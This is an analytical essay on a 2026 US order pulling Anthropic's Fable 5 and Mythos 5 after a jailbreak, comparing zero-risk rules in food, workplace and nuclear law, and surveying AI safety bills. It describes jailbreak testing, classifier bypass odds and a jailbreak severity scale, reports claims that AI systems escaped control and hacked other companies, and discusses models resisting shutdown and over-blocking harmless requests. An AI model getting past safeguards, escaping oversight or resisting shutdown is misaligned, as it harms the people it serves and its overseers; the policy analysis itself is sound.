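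In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this kind of assessment. House members had already sent a letter asking for the factual basis and technical evaluation behind the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Outsiders would find Kessler's account hard to check because officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*).

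### Tests, a new filter and the return on 1 July

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave other models the tasks from the Amazon report. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic tried eight models on the single exploit, and all of them could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

These results strongly support Anthropic's claim that the answers in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak might have unlocked, because a demonstration shows only the minimum severity of a jailbreak, just as a capability test shows only the minimum ability of a model. To find out whether this jailbreak unlocked the model's most dangerous skills, testers would have to try it on flaws that weaker models can't find. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed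 no such skills, and nobody has published evidence that it did.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If the figure were exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent, and monitoring may catch a person who keeps trying. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. But the figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards would resist a new one.

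CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) says these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look actively for security risks and deal with them, to work on standards for later models, and to tell officials about malicious use.

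### How the demand for zero returns

Herrera and Nolan write that, according to press accounts, officials insisted during the negotiations on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also lists making the models impossible to jailbreak as one option, but notes that this may be unachievable.

Requiring proof that nobody can get past a model's safeguards, like requiring proof that the model lacks a capability, means requiring proof of a negative. Testers cannot try everything, and one success by anyone refutes the claim. Under such a rule, a developer could not avoid having to prove a negative by assuming the worst about its model's capabilities and relying on safeguards.

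Making filters stricter doesn't solve the problem, because stopping the last few harmful requests means wrongly blocking many more harmless ones. Suppose a model receives ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that stops 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others misses 10 harmful requests and blocks about 50,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting that stops 99.9% and wrongly blocks 5% still misses one harmful request and blocks about 500,000 harmless ones.

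| Setting | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | About 50,000 |
| Strict | 1 | About 500,000 |

The strict setting stops nine more harmful requests a day and blocks about 450,000 more harmless ones. That could be worth it if any of the nine could lead to a catastrophe. But only a setting that blocks every request is certain to stop the tenth harmful one.

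Fable 5's users had already run into this trade-off. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says the model's filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and gives the question "What is protein?" as an example. The classifier Anthropic added in June flags harmless programming requests more often than its predecessor did. Anthropic narrowed its biology filters in August but still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 therefore "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

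The government eventually accepted a filter that sometimes fails, together with monitoring and promises of cooperation. Officials restored access because they judged the remaining risk tolerable, but they published no standard that another developer could use to predict whether it would get the same decision.

### The case for acting on one failure

A government can have good reasons to act on a single jailbreak. Anyone who learns a working technique can post it online for thousands of people to copy. A day after hearing of a jailbreak, officials may still not know whether it is narrow or universal, and the developer reassuring them has a commercial interest in the answer. The discovery also suggests that the tests before release missed something. If a hosted model is taken offline unnecessarily, the company can restore it within hours, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a bank or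 a power grid.

These reasons support a short pause better than an open-ended ban. Anthropic had predicted that people would find narrow jailbreaks, so finding one was weak evidence that its safeguards were worse than it had claimed. A universal jailbreak, or a narrow one that unlocked an ability no other public model had, would have been much stronger evidence. A pause also hurts security, since defenders lose access to the model too. If any reported jailbreak can get a product pulled from the market, companies may become less willing to share their findings with the government, and a competitor may be tempted to report a trivial one.

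The June order set no test for ending the pause. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the concern, so the company had to work out during negotiations what would satisfy the government. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Freifeld and Shepardson report that the Commerce Department was using this power over emerging technologies for the first time, and that experts questioned whether export rules cover a model that people use remotely. Mayer Brown notes that a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Kessler told Congress that several departments review export licence applications but don't have to review such letters.

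### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the scores to get a provisional level.

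| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Available tools do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| How many different tasks does it work on? | A single flaw | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| How easily can someone turn it into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
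| How easily can attackers find it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

If a jailbreak scores zero on the first question, the assessment stops and the level is 0. Otherwise assessors may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the problem.

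The Amazon jailbreak would have rated 0 on Anthropic's evidence, because weaker models produced the same results, but by the officials' account it would have scored high on both of the first two questions. The scale alone could not have settled this disagreement, but it would have shown both sides that they needed to test whether the jailbreak let Fable 5 do things that other available models could not.

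Because a jailbreak is rated by comparison with existing tools, its rating can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

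A moving baseline is reasonable for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, since blocking one route to help that is freely available elsewhere protects almost nobody. But like comparisons between successive models, it can hide a rise in total danger. Riegler and colleagues welcome the scale's attention to real harm but note that it may not become a standard independent of the companies. Anthropic is helping to write the rules for grading its own failures, and under its draft, the incident that made it lose 18 days of sales would probably have been rated informational at most.

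The draft also leaves open what a government should do at each level. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks.

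## How food, workplace and nuclear law have treated zero risk

The US government published no safety standard to explain its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. Food, workplace and nuclear regulators have worked under written standards for decades, and judges have often had to decide whether those standards require zero risk. American courts have enforced a zero-risk rule where Congress clearly wrote one, but they have declined to read one into words like "safe" or "adequate".

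### A ban at any dose

The best-known zero-risk rule is the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to American food law in 1958. For most additives, regulators decide which uses are safe, so they can take the dose into account. But once appropriate tests show that an additive causes cancer in people or animals, the clause forbids regulators to approve it in any amount, whatever its benefits. Cooper, a former chief lawyer of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* that two similar clauses cover colourings and drugs for farm animals.

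The FDA had provoked the ban by allowing small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Congressman James Delaney said this had opened a door to carcinogens, and that it "should be slammed shut and locked". Scientists also told Congress that nobody could determine a safe dose of a carcinogen, according to Judge Schroeder's account of this history in *Les v. Reilly* (1992).

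Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, made the same argument in 1960, when Congress extended the ban to colourings. He said scientists could judge whether a substance caused cancer but had no reliable basis for choosing a safe dose. If they later found a reliable way to set safe doses, he said, he would ask Congress for permission to use it.

### How better detection made the ban stricter

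The wording of the clause hardly changed over the next thirty years, but it came to cover far more substances. According to the cosmetics industry's trade association, four human carcinogens were known in 1958 and 37 by 1978, when more than 500 substances were known to cause cancer in animals. Its list of animal carcinogens included vitamins C and D, calcium and protein. Judge Williams, who reports these figures in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), thought the industry exaggerated the clause's threat to ordinary food, partly because the law exempts ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe.

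Chemists also became better at finding traces. A few molecules of any bottle pass into the drink inside it, so the number of "additives" chemists find in a drink depends partly on how sensitive their instruments are. A law that sets the permitted amount at zero in practice allows any amount too small for the best laboratory to detect, and that amount keeps shrinking.

By the 1980s, scientists could also estimate how dangerous a small dose was, and some of the estimates were tiny. For the cosmetic dye Orange No. 17, a government panel put the lifetime risk of cancer at one in 19 billion at worst. If all 240 million or so Americans of the time had run that risk, the expected number of cancers would have been

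240 million ÷ 19 billion ≈ 0.013

The FDA called such risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and approved the dye, along with Red No. 19, whose risk was one in nine million at worst. It proposed to ignore any lifetime risk below one in a million. For comparison, the industry association calculated that eating one peanut containing the permitted amount of a natural toxin every 250 days would carry a one-in-a-million risk.

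The consumer group Public Citizen sued and won. Williams agreed that the risks were trivial, but concluded "with some reluctance" that Congress had allowed no exception. He also noticed that the ban could make people less safe. The zero-risk rule applied only to carcinogens, so a company barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk could lawfully switch to one that was poisonous in some other way and carried a one-in-10-million risk.

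### *Les v. Reilly* and the 1996 replacement

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, tried a similar exception. In 1988 it found that four pesticides caused cancer but still allowed their residues in processed food because it considered the risk negligible. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the EPA generally set the limit for negligible risk at one additional cancer per million people over a lifetime.

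The law treated pesticides inconsistently. The EPA could allow a carcinogenic pesticide on raw tomatoes, and its residue could legally remain in tomato sauce if it was no more concentrated than the limit for the raw fruit. If processing concentrated the residue beyond that limit, the Delaney Clause banned it. The National Academy of Sciences had found that how much a residue concentrated might have little to do with the risk of cancer, so the law could ban a weaker carcinogen while permitting a stronger one.

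Schroeder and the two other judges overturned the EPA's decision anyway. They accepted that the agency's system might be more sensible than Congress's, but wrote, "If there is to be a change, it is for Congress to direct."

The Supreme Court let the ruling stand. EPA officials then said that at least 32 pesticides might face a ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. William Reilly, who had led the agency during the case, warned that farmers might replace the banned pesticides with more harmful ones. A spokesman for the California Farm Bureau told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that farmers could probably find other chemicals or methods to replace the four pesticides in the lawsuit, but were nervous about what regulators might restrict next.

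In 1996, Congress changed the law to set a single standard for pesticide residues on raw and processed food. The EPA must now find a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure" to the residue. This is still a demanding test, but the agency can once again consider the dose and set a maximum. "Aggregate" means that the EPA must add up a person's exposure from different sources, so a company can't defend each small addition separately. AI developers can do that when they compare each new model only with the one before.

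The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* stresses that the 1996 act did not repeal the Delaney Clause for other additives. Regulators still use the clause. In November 2026 the FDA cited it when withdrawing permission for certain uses of three solvents in colourings (*FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives*, Food Safety Magazine, 2026), although industry had also abandoned some of those uses.

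### "Safe" does not mean free of risk

American workplace law tells the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to set standards that are reasonably necessary or appropriate for "safe or healthful employment". The law has no Delaney Clause, but OSHA treated carcinogens much as that clause did. It assumed that no level of exposure was safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage without being ruined. On this basis it cut the limit for benzene, a chemical that can cause leukaemia, from ten parts per million of air to one.

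In the Benzene case (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on workers' exposure to benzene because the agency had not first found that the existing limit left workers facing a significant risk. Justice Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly insignificant, but wrote that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes.

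Stevens also drew on the act's history. An early draft would have protected workers from "any" impairment of health. Congress changed the word to "material" after a senator asked whether employers in Florida would have to do something about mosquitoes.

OSHA had argued that industry should have to prove a safe level existed. Stevens replied that OSHA itself had to show a significant risk was more likely than not. The agency could rely on cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it did not need anything close to scientific certainty.

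OSHA might have won if it had tried to make this finding. An industry witness estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that gives each worker a risk of up to

2 ÷ (6 × 30,000) × 45 = 1 in 2,000

which is only half of Stevens's one-in-a-thousand example. OSHA had dismissed the estimate as too low and insisted that it must choose the most protective feasible limit in any case.

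Only four of the nine justices adopted the significant-risk test, and three of those four joined the passage on the burden of proof. A fifth voted against OSHA because he thought Congress had given it no guidance on how safe workplaces should be. Even so, OSHA tried to make all its later regulations conform to Stevens's opinion, according to the H2O online casebook.

### Adequate protection from nuclear accidents

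A nuclear accident can kill many people at once, so nuclear law is perhaps a closer comparison for AI than food dye law. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. In 1985 the commission adopted a rule that generally required existing plants to make safety improvements only if the benefits justified the costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objected that the law never allowed the commission to consider costs.

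In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), Judge Mikva described two levels of protection. The commission must require adequate protection whatever it costs, and may then require more, taking costs into account. Adequate protection does not have to mean "zero risk", and Mikva thought it almost certainly never would. The court threw out the commission's 1985 rule because it allowed costs to influence what counted as adequate. According to NRC guidance, a 1988 amendment removed costs from that decision, and the amended rule survived a further challenge.

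A standard can therefore accept some risk without letting a company argue that safety is too expensive. Mikva quotes an earlier decision by the commission's predecessor that a nuclear plant is "no safer because it is needed". Similarly, an AI model's usefulness to medicine may be a reason to accept its risk, but does not reduce it.

Nuclear law also deals with the catch-22 that worried critics of SB 1047. In 1961 the Supreme Court let a company start building a reactor before regulators had decided whether it would be safe to operate. The company built at its own expense, and regulators could not count the money it had spent as a reason to let the reactor operate.

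### Antibiotics and the European courts

European judges have rejected zero risk more explicitly. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to people, but nobody had proved it. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma, which made another of the four, both sued. They complained that the EU was pursuing an unrealistic policy of "zero risk", according to a court press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

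The Court of First Instance agreed with the companies on the principle but upheld both bans, using the same reasoning in each case. It explained in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002) that regulators may not use zero risk as their test, because nobody can prove scientifically that an antibiotic in feed poses "no current or future risk". They also may not ban a product because of a purely hypothetical danger. But if the available science adequately supports the existence of a risk, they can act before anyone has proved how likely or serious it is. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept.

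The EU's scientific committee had found too little evidence that virginiamycin posed a risk, and had not advised withdrawing it. The court allowed the Council to disagree if it had examined the evidence carefully and impartially. The Council had not consulted the committee about Alpharma's antibiotic. The court accepted this because the institutions already had research on related antibiotics and had decided to keep "dual-use" antibiotics, which doctors also prescribe, out of animal feed.

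The rejection of zero risk also protects companies that want a restriction lifted. In *Case Law*, the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises the EU rule that regulators cannot require proof that no risk exists before they lift a precautionary measure. American officials reportedly wanted this kind of proof from Anthropic when they asked for guardrails that nobody could bypass.

EU legislators can still write strict bans. Their 2009 pesticide regulation generally bars approval of substances with certain harmful properties, such as causing cancer, regardless of how much people would be exposed to them.

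### May a legislature require zero risk?

U.S. law appears to allow a zero-risk requirement as long as the legislature makes its intention clear. The Supreme Court justices who rejected OSHA's rule said that they would have read the act differently if its purpose had been to eliminate "completely and with absolute certainty any risk of serious harm". The judges in the dye and pesticide cases doubted that the Delaney Clause was sensible but enforced it anyway. EU courts examine more closely whether a measure responds to a real risk and is proportionate to it, but they still allow complete bans.

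How strictly a court would read an AI law would therefore depend heavily on its wording. None of these rulings would have bound a California court interpreting SB 1047, but they suggest how a judge would probably have read it. "Unreasonable risk" and "reasonable assurance" resemble "safe" and "adequate protection", so a judge would be unlikely to read them as requiring certainty. "Reasonably exclude the possibility" sounds stricter, but the word "reasonably" would have allowed a similar reading. A law that banned any model with a specified ability, whatever its safeguards, would leave much less room for that reading.

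Even the Delaney Clause bans an additive only when tests show that it causes cancer, and does not require anyone to prove that it cannot. An additive that passes the tests must still meet the ordinary safety standard, but regulators can approve it without ruling out every conceivable cancer risk. Scientists judge whether the evidence shows that an additive causes cancer, and if they find that it does, the ban is mandatory.

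The closest AI equivalent of the Delaney Clause would be a ban on releasing any model that testers have found able to help a novice make a biological weapon, however good its filters. A developer could comply if competent tests didn't find this ability. A rule that blocked every model until its developer proved it lacked the ability would go well beyond Delaney, and no developer could meet it with the tests available today.

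A ban that depends on a positive finding gives companies a reason to avoid finding anything. AI developers do much of their own testing, and the results depend strongly on how they elicit a model's capabilities. Such a ban would therefore reward weak tests unless independent testers checked the work.

### The case for an absolute ban

Williams did not admire the Delaney Clause, but he explained why a sensible legislature might have passed it. The public feared cancer. Colourings had little value beyond appearance, and manufacturers had safer substitutes, so mistakenly banning one would do little harm. Congress could amend the law if the science changed.

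An absolute ban is also simple to apply. The FDA had to carry out a full risk assessment, on top of the animal tests, before it could use its exception for trivial risks. In such an assessment, regulators fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions that they choose partly on policy grounds. A company can dispute each assumption, but under a ban at any dose it can dispute only whether the substance causes cancer.

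Absolute bans are also hard to lobby away, though the record is mixed. The EPA could not relax the pesticide rule by itself, so the rule's critics needed an act of Congress. But companies and officials found ways to postpone the consequences of bans. The 1960 law let existing dyes stay on the market for two and a half years while scientists tested them, and allowed the government to extend that period. Three dyes were still on the market under this temporary arrangement in 1987. One of them, Red No. 3, lost its approval for cosmetics in 1990 but stayed in food, as Shaheen recounts in a law review article. Campaigners invoked the Delaney Clause against it in 2022, and the FDA withdrew its approval for food in 2025.

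### How far the comparison with AI goes

Flemming's argument applies quite well to AI. He wanted to deny officials discretion because nobody could tell them how to use it, and nobody today can reliably estimate the chance that someone will misuse a new model to cause a catastrophe. Toxicologists also give animals much larger doses than people would consume because a small, short study might otherwise miss a real effect, and AI testers switch off refusals and retrain models for much the same reason.

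Better detection could also make an absolute ban on hazardous AI capabilities stricter. As elicitation improves, testers will find abilities in old models that earlier tests missed. The ban could then cover models that regulators had already approved, even if legislators never changed the law.

Unlike an AI model, a chemical keeps the same properties after sale. Scientists may learn more about benomyl, one of the four pesticides in the 1992 case, but they are still testing the same substance. People can modify a model after its release, so a test of the original may reveal little about the version in use a year later. Congress didn't have to decide in the Delaney Clause how much modification a manufacturer should answer for, but legislators writing an AI law would.

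The availability of substitutes is also a weaker argument for a zero-risk rule in AI. Lipstick makers can use another shade of orange, but a biologist who needs a model that understands viruses can't use one that doesn't. Williams said that Congress could not have thought it trivial to ban essential foods, and general scientific ability is closer to an essential food than to a dye. Where substitutes exist, they may be less safe. If a law kept a well-guarded hosted model off the market because of its hacking ability, some customers would probably turn to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has similar ability in AISI's tests and can't be withdrawn.

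The numerical limits from these fields are also hard to apply to AI. The FDA's one-in-a-million limit applied to each person's lifetime risk of cancer. If all 240 million Americans had faced that risk, about 240 would have developed cancer as a result. A one-in-a-million chance that a model's release leads to a pandemic killing 240 million people works out to 240 expected deaths, but many people would find it much harder to accept, because the harm would come all at once and society might not recover.

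Nuclear regulation is a better guide here than food law because, like AI safety rules, it deals with rare disasters that affect many people. But the NRC can work out what "adequate protection" requires for machines that engineers designed and understand. There is not yet an agreed set of equivalent precautions for frontier models, so a legislator who copied "adequate protection" into an AI law would leave a regulator to decide almost all the important requirements.

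## Risk thresholds in current AI laws and in the bills of 2026

None of the main AI safety laws in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to prove that its model cannot help cause a catastrophe. They mostly let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, then require the developer to publish its reasoning or defend it to a regulator. The American bills of 2026 vary much more in what they would allow. One would ban a class of AI systems outright, while another would accept a hazardous capability if the model's benefits outweighed its risks.

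### State laws that rely on disclosure

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that sets thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident counts only if the model helped with a mass-casualty weapon, committed certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The law doesn't specify how likely such an incident can be before the developer has to withhold the model.

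California can fine developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, so a company with a lax framework can lawfully release a model that a company with a stricter one could not. This gives companies a reason to promise little, and Stelling and colleagues had already found their promises vague. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this, because customers and legislators can compare them, and a company that materially changes its framework has to publish its reasons.

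*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach because legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better laws. Ziosi considers disclosure insufficient and wants California to develop stronger evaluators and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

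The case for gathering evidence first is stronger for hosted models than for open-weight ones, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model if the evidence shows that it is dangerous.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This prohibition did not require zero risk. It used the same unreasonable-risk test as SB 1047, so a developer could have met it by adding safeguards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to replace much of it with wording modelled on SB 53, and the replacement left out the prohibition. The final act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has also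 adopted a framework similar to SB 53.

### The European Union's power to restrict a model

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more control over the model itself. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include serious threats to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The act does not set a maximum level of risk. A Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Providers that sign it define their own risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and explain when they would consider a risk acceptable.

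Developers also have to leave a safety margin, because tests may miss an ability, the model may improve later, and people may get around the safeguards. If a developer finds the risk unacceptable by its own criteria, it must not put the model on the market until it has reduced the risk. It explains its decision to the European Commission in a report on the model.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, so it can challenge the standard a developer proposes. It can evaluate a model itself and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

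This lets the standard become stricter as testing improves, without a new law. But two developers may set different limits for the same danger, and neither can be sure in advance which limits the Commission will accept. The code also doesn't set a fixed size for the safety margin. A developer that doubts its own tests should leave a larger margin, but a developer that has tested badly may not know how much it has missed.

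### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

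The wording had changed since the announcement. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as a system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. Some models already on the market might have met that definition. OpenAI's o3, for example, had beaten most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, and the same kind of model could also write software and translate documents. The later wording, which uses "beats" and "most", makes the ban narrower, though still hard to apply.

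To show that its model falls outside the ban, a developer would need to know which tasks count and which humans to compare it with. For example, a regulator might list 100 tasks, and the model might beat a typical adult at 70 of them but specialists at only 30. The model would be superintelligent if the comparison were with a typical adult, but not if it were with specialists. Adding or removing tasks could also change the answer. Even with a fixed list, the model's failures would prove little unless the testers had brought out its best performance.

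The other half of the definition is even harder to test, because nobody can stage the disempowerment of humanity. Evaluators could test for abilities that disempowerment would probably require, such as evading oversight or acquiring money and computers without permission. A model that clearly lacks all of these abilities is outside the ban. If a model has some of them, whether the ban applies depends on how well people would defend themselves, which no test of the model can measure.

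These uncertainties count against whoever has the burden of proof. In an American criminal trial, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had built a banned system. A vague definition would favour the defendant, and a court might refuse to enforce the ban if people could not tell what it prohibited. But the bill would also require federal approval before companies deploy advanced systems, according to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). A developer would presumably have to persuade the regulator, so doubts about the definition would count against the developer.

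A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would run the approval system. Until the department had enough staff and clear rules, the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. A small developer could show that it was outside the pause by counting its training operations, so the pause is much easier to administer than the ban. But it would stop large models even if no one had found them dangerous.

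### Precursors and the removal of capabilities

The department would also look for signs that a system is approaching superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include a system's ability to give "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Stan, by contrast, reports that the bill's summary treats self-modification as a warning sign.

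The difference matters because ordinary models may already have some of these characteristics. A chatbot that can write a convincing lie has some capacity to deceive people. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, people who used the model wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people who had only the internet. A regulator could use the precursors as warning signs to decide which systems to examine. But banning the precursors without further limits might remove every frontier model from the market, because a developer could hardly prove that a model that writes fluent English has no capacity to deceive.

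The sponsors also want the government to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". The same ability lets a model break into a company's network with permission, to test its security, or without permission. Safeguards could stop the unauthorised attacks but would leave the ability in place, while removing the ability would also take it away from defenders.

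Subverting shutdown commands, another of their examples, raises a similar problem. A model needs the same knowledge of computers to stop a program from closing as it does to manage programs for a customer. Testers can check whether it resists shutdown in many situations, but passing those tests wouldn't show that it is unable to resist.

Current removal methods would make the department's job difficult even with better examples. Proud and Fram found that unlearned skills could return after very little training, and Moonshot's attempt to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill had only a modest effect. The department could order a developer to try these methods, but to certify that they had worked, it would need the same evidence of absence that developers struggle to provide. Without that evidence, it would have to accept the remaining risk or have the system destroyed, and the sponsors provide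 for supervised destruction only of superintelligence.

### Would a ban make people safer?

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, calls a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research, improve productivity and lower costs. It also argues that the ban would give China a strategic advantage without eliminating the risks.

Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he too looks forward to medical breakthroughs. That fairly answers the objection that the bill would stop AI research altogether, but the bill could still delay some breakthroughs. Some may need models more capable than those the limit allows, and the pause could last a long time if Congress were slow to fund the new department.

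To address China, the sponsors would direct the US government to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls. Roll Call reports that some critics, including people in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. They have a strong case if the aim is to keep dangerous models out of everyone's hands, because an American pause would not have stopped the release of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. A pause would still prevent accidents at American companies.

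The sponsors rely heavily on such accidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI systems had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. It also quotes the three companies' earlier promises to stop or delay development if they could not keep it safe, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to keep them. These incidents are good evidence that voluntary commitments are too weak, but they don't establish where a ban should begin, because the systems involved presumably did not meet the bill's definition of superintelligence.

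Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The Associated Press wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on even modest AI rules.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wanted SB 1047's $500 million figure dropped, published its proposed *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December 2026. The act would require independent safety tests before developers use or deploy certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The institute points out that no federal law requires a risk evaluation before release.

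Combining tests with a ban could avoid some of the Sanders bill's problems. A ban that applied only when independent testers found a specified ability would work like the Delaney Clause, in that developers would not have to prove that the ability was absent and could not protect themselves by testing badly. A ban on every system that testers could not clear would have the same problem as a zero-possibility rule. The requirement to test before use would also have to exempt the tests, because testing a model requires running it. Companies would probably object to giving up control of the tests.

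### Government power to block a release

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care rather than depend on a banned class. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that developers of the most advanced models would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court.

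The commerce secretary might also be able to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A developer can provide such proof by sharing its test plans, results and security measures and explaining why it chose them. It doesn't have to show that the model lacks a capability, although the government could still decide that the model was too dangerous to release.

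The headline of Rozen (2026), *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, includes the word "known". The duty would be weaker if it covered only risks that a company already knew about, and it could reward the company for not looking for others. Legislators could prevent this by also requiring companies to search for risks, or by letting someone else do the testing. The senators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models.

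The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and on 29 September Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. It was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

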